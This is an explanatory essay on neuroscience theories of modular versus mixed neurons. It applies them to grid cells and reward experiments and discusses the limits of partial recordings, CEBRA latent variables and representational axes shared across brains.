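The theory of modular and mixed neurons is about single cells, and its best-developed application is to grid cells. Each of these neurons, found in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice. Two 2019 studies tested whether learning where to find a reward changes this pattern, and their results seemed to conflict.

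Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *The Entorhinal Cognitive Map is Attracted to Goals*, trained rats to find three rewards hidden at new locations on a board each day. They compared recordings made before and after learning, both with no food on the board. Between 80% and 90% of grid cells had at least one firing field that moved significantly towards a reward site. Fields that began near a site moved the most, and those more than about 30 cm away hardly moved. The hexagonal pattern was less regular on the board than in a familiar open area without such goals. Differences in the rats' paths, speed or heading did not explain the changes.

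In *Remembered Reward Locations Restructure Entorhinal Spatial Maps*, Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo alternated between sessions in which rats foraged for randomly scattered food and sessions in which they had to go to a particular rewarded place. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the grids rotated between the two tasks but the cells still encoded only position. In their reading, the cells recorded by Boccara and colleagues instead came to mix position with reward.

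Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of combinations of reward and position that occurred in each experiment. Random foraging allowed every combination, though some were much more common than others. In Boccara and colleagues' experiment, the reward sites were fixed for the day, so most combinations never occurred. Whittington and colleagues had first tried to explain the difference with their theorem about independent sources, but that theorem covers neither experiment, because reward and position were statistically dependent in both.

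To see how this affects energy use, suppose an animal runs around a circular track, and its neurons must encode both its position and its displacement from the reward, each as an angle. One neuron's activity could be the sum of a cosine of position, a cosine of displacement and a constant that keeps the activity from going negative.

| | Reward can be anywhere | Reward at one of two sites a quarter of a lap apart |
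|---|---|---|
| Displacements possible at each position | All | Two |
| Smallest constant for the mixed neuron | 2 | 0.77 |
| Its square | 4 | 0.59 |
| Sum of squares for two separate neurons | 2 | 2 |

If the reward can be anywhere, both cosines will sometimes be −1 together, so separate neurons are more efficient than a mixed neuron. With two fixed reward sites, we can place the peaks of the cosines so that they partly cancel at every position, which makes a mixed neuron more efficient.

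Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to report their position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was at a random place, and in the others it was at one of two fixed places. The networks kept separate neurons for position and reward as the share of rooms with fixed places increased. Their neurons became mixed only when every room used the fixed places.

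The explanation depends on the period over which we count combinations. Boccara and colleagues chose new sites every day, so over several weeks their rats met many combinations of reward and position. If the entorhinal cortex minimised its energy use over weeks, the theory would predict separate neurons in both experiments. Counting only one day's combinations gives the right prediction, but entorhinal firing fields were still clustered around the previous day's sites the next morning, which suggests a longer memory. The theory predicts that neurons will mix the two variables, but not that firing fields will move towards rewards or that this effect will weaken with distance.

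The two experiments may also differ less than the theory requires. According to Nautilus' *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain's Map of the World*, the grids in Butler and colleagues' study deformed too, with closer spacing near the reward. With only one rewarded place, displacement from the reward is position measured from a different starting point, so recordings from that task alone can't show which of the two a cell encodes.

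A better test would use the same animals and reward sites and vary only how often rewards appear at random places. If range matters, a modest share of random sessions should keep grid cells purely spatial, even though reward and position would still be strongly correlated. If correlation matters instead, the mixing should decrease gradually as random sessions become more common.

### Grid-cell modules

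Grid cells form groups called modules. Cells in the same module have lattices that are shifted copies of one another, while lattices differ between modules, usually in spacing. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues explain this separation by the ratios between spatial frequencies.

As with oscillations in time, a single neuron can efficiently combine a frequency with its whole-number multiples, but separate neurons should carry other frequencies. Take the signals cos x and cos(√2 x), where x is position on a straight track. After two and a half periods of the slower signal, it equals −1 and the faster one equals −0.98. A neuron that mixes both signals therefore needs a constant whose square is at least 3.9, while two separate neurons need constants whose squares add up to only 2.

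In 2012, Stensola and colleagues found that the spacing of successive modules in rats differs by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which fits this account. But the frequencies are an assumption of the range argument. The claim that an efficient code for position should use such frequencies comes from an earlier grid-cell model by Dorrell and colleagues.

Both of these explanations came after the data. Researchers had described grid modules more than ten years before the range theory appeared, and the reward experiments were five years old by then. The explanation of ON and OFF channels in the retina also accounts for a pattern that was already known. The theory's advance predictions concerned artificial networks. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues derived from the linear theorem that removing extreme combinations should cause mixing, then confirmed this in nonlinear networks. For the brain, Zhou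 and Klindt derived a prediction about which neurons should match between two macaques, but they tested it on existing recordings and the result was not statistically significant.

### A variable nobody measured

In the three-object network of Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, purely modular neurons looked mixed when the analysis left out one object. The effect is easy to reproduce with numbers. Suppose an apple and a banana are each one unit to the left (−1) or right (+1) of a landmark, independently of each other. In half the trials, an orange is also at −1 or +1 at random. In the other half, it lies midway between the apple and the banana. All eight combinations of extreme positions occur, so the theory predicts separate neurons for the three objects. One neuron encodes only the orange and fires at 1 plus the orange's position. An experimenter who doesn't know about the orange will measure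 these average rates:

| | Banana left | Banana right |
|---|---|---|
| Apple left | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Apple right | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A regression on the apple and the banana gives each a weight of 0.25, so the neuron seems to respond equally to both. The regression explains a sixth of the variance, and the experimenter could easily mistake the rest for noise. Adding the orange to the regression reduces both weights to zero.

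Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. If all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and all the green ones are unripe, a response to colour looks like a response to ripeness. They suggest using apples that can be green when ripe, so that colour and ripeness vary independently. This is harder when nobody has thought of the missing variable. In the example with the apple, banana and orange, assigning the apple's and banana's positions at random isn't enough, because the orange's position depends on theirs in half the trials.

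Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues attribute only some of the mixing in the entorhinal cortex to this artefact. They accept that some cells respond to both position and velocity, which the grid system needs to track an animal's movement. The artefact is most likely in exploratory analyses, which test many cells for combinations of the few variables an experimenter happened to record.

### What a partial recording can establish

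The theorems describe all the neurons in a population and all its inputs. Han and colleagues cite an estimate of about 35 million neurons in the primary visual cortex of a primate, while recordings of single neurons usually cover a few hundred sites across several areas. A target that is linearly decodable from such a sample is also linearly decodable from the whole population, because a decoder can give the other neurons a weight of zero. But if decoding from the sample fails, the missing information may be in unrecorded neurons.

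The uniqueness of single-neuron tuning is harder to establish, because a sample of neurons can disprove it but can't prove it. If we can rotate two recorded neurons together without making any activity negative, we can do the same in the whole population and leave all other neurons alone, so the population's tuning isn't unique for those inputs. But if the recorded neurons can't be rotated among themselves, one of them might still rotate with an unrecorded neuron.

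Sampling stimuli has the opposite effect from sampling neurons. Each additional stimulus adds responses that must stay nonnegative, so it can rule out rotations but never allow new ones. If the representation is unique for a few stimuli, it is therefore unique for the full set, but a rotation that keeps the responses to those few nonnegative may fail for the rest. Real experiments sample both neurons and stimuli, so their recordings can't strictly establish whether the full representation is unique.

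Noise makes even the zeros on which uniqueness depends hard to find. If a neuron responds to a stimulus with 0.1 spikes per second and its spikes occur at random, it has a 37% chance of staying silent throughout ten one-second trials. An experimenter could easily record its response as zero, even though the neuron is weakly active and a small rotation would be possible.

Decoding a feature from a recording doesn't show that the brain uses it, just as a successful probe doesn't show that an artificial network uses a feature. As Pohl and colleagues point out, activity in one area can spread to another that plays no part in processing the feature, so a decoder can recover the feature from both. Experimenters may therefore be wrong about which targets a population serves.

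*A memory model of rodent spatial navigation* proposes that most grid cells encode properties of the surroundings other than position, such as lighting or electronic noise, and fire where the animal remembers encountering them. If this is right, the range argument about position and reward starts from the wrong list of sources, even though the firing patterns it was meant to explain are the same.

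### Latent variables fitted to recordings

Recordings from different animals contain different neurons, so some researchers compare latent variables fitted to the recordings instead. In 2023, Schneider, Lee and Mathis introduced CEBRA, a method that trains a network to map neural activity to points in a low-dimensional space. For each moment in a recording, the network learns to pick out a matching moment from a set of others. Two moments match if they are close in time or if the animal was behaving similarly in both.

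CEBRA is trained on the same kind of task as contrastive predictive coding, so a version of Roeder and colleagues' theorem applies. If two CEBRA networks give the same probabilities for which moments match, and they satisfy the diversity condition, an invertible linear map relates their latent variables. Two laboratories that analyse the same recording in the same way can therefore expect the same latent variables up to such a map, given enough data and successful training.

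That guarantee covers only the output of the network the researchers fitted. It doesn't make the tuning of the recorded neurons unique or show that the brain uses the latent variables. It also holds only for a given definition of a match. If moments in the light-and-tone recording match whenever they have the same number of signals, the light alone matches the tone alone, and the best network need not separate them, although the neurons do. If moments match only when they have the same signals, the latent variables will separate the two.

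The theorem compares two networks on the same inputs, so to expect agreement between animals, we must also assume that their recordings contain the same information about which moments match. If one animal's electrode missed the neurons that respond to the tone, the latent variables could differ even with perfect training.

### Preferred axes shared across brains

If energy costs and nonnegativity determine tuning up to permutation, two brains that face the same demands should contain similar neurons. Khosla and colleagues (2024), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found some support for this. In both vision and hearing, tuning was aligned across brains and across trained networks, and the networks' axes were aligned with those of sensory cortex. Like the earlier results from artificial networks, this is evidence against arbitrary rotations,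 but it doesn't show a one-to-one match.

Thobani and colleagues accept that preferred axes exist, but in their comparisons, matching individual units predicted one subject's responses from another's less well than regression did. In human brain scans, this may be weak evidence about individual neurons, because each measured point combines the activity of many neurons. In mice, the recording will usually miss a neuron's closest counterpart in another animal.

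Sampling can't be the whole explanation. Matching units also did worst among the copies of AlexNet, where Thobani and colleagues could measure every unit at the centre of the image. They suggest, but have not yet tested, an intermediate class of mappings in which small groups of neurons correspond across animals but neurons can mix within each group. This would fit the weaker uniqueness result of Dorrell and colleagues, in which the best population keeps certain groups of neurons separate but leaves the neurons within each group free to rotate. A single neuron's tuning curve might then not carry over from one animal to another, even though its group's tuning would.
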